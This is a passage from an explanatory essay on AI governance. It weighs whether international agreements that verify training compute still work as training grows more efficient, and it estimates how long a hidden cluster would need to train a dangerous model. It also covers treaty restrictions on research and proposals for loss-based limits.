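An actor's total capacity may be a better sign of its research strength than its largest run. An official who looked only at Anthropic's largest released model would overlook most of the computing that could go into experiments. The bound includes all of that computing, though it far overestimates the amount used in any one run.

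Nobody seems to have tested this relationship across many developers, and DeepSeek is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. It produced V3 and R1 with access to a small fraction of OpenAI's chips. Skilled researchers can make up for some missing hardware and can learn from methods others have published.

### Can agreements still rely on compute?

On LessWrong, backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed agreements based on verifying compute. Plan A, for example, would make new training methods public and monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to use those methods dangerously, and backslashN suggested that they might be already.

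Vladimir Nesov replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. By Nesov's estimate, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and inspectors have a good chance of finding a site large enough to do that in 90 days.

Another commenter, 2001zhaozhao, thought the main effect would be to shorten how long a pause in AI development could last, because secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes.

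Suppose the largest site that could escape detection has 10,000 H100e, enough for 3.1×10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and training methods become six times as efficient each year. If a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today, the hidden site could train one after about 23 months. If it takes 10^26 FLOP, the site could do so after about eight months. Each tenfold reduction in the compute required therefore shortens the delay an agreement could provide by about 15 months.

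Slowing the improvement in methods to twofold a year would lengthen the eight months to 20. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts AI research for this reason. Plan A would do the opposite by publishing new methods, so it depends much more on finding every large cluster.

Verifying a ban on research is harder than counting chips. Finding out what researchers are working on may require interviews and whistleblowers, and a good idea can spread without appearing in customs records or satellite images.

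Some people at the leading companies want to limit other things instead of, or in addition to, compute. McCandlish argues that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers this much better than using compute alone, because more efficient training accounts for a large part of the recent acceleration.

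Loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out. Outsiders also can't measure it unless the developer gives them access to the model or its records, whereas they can estimate chips and power without permission.
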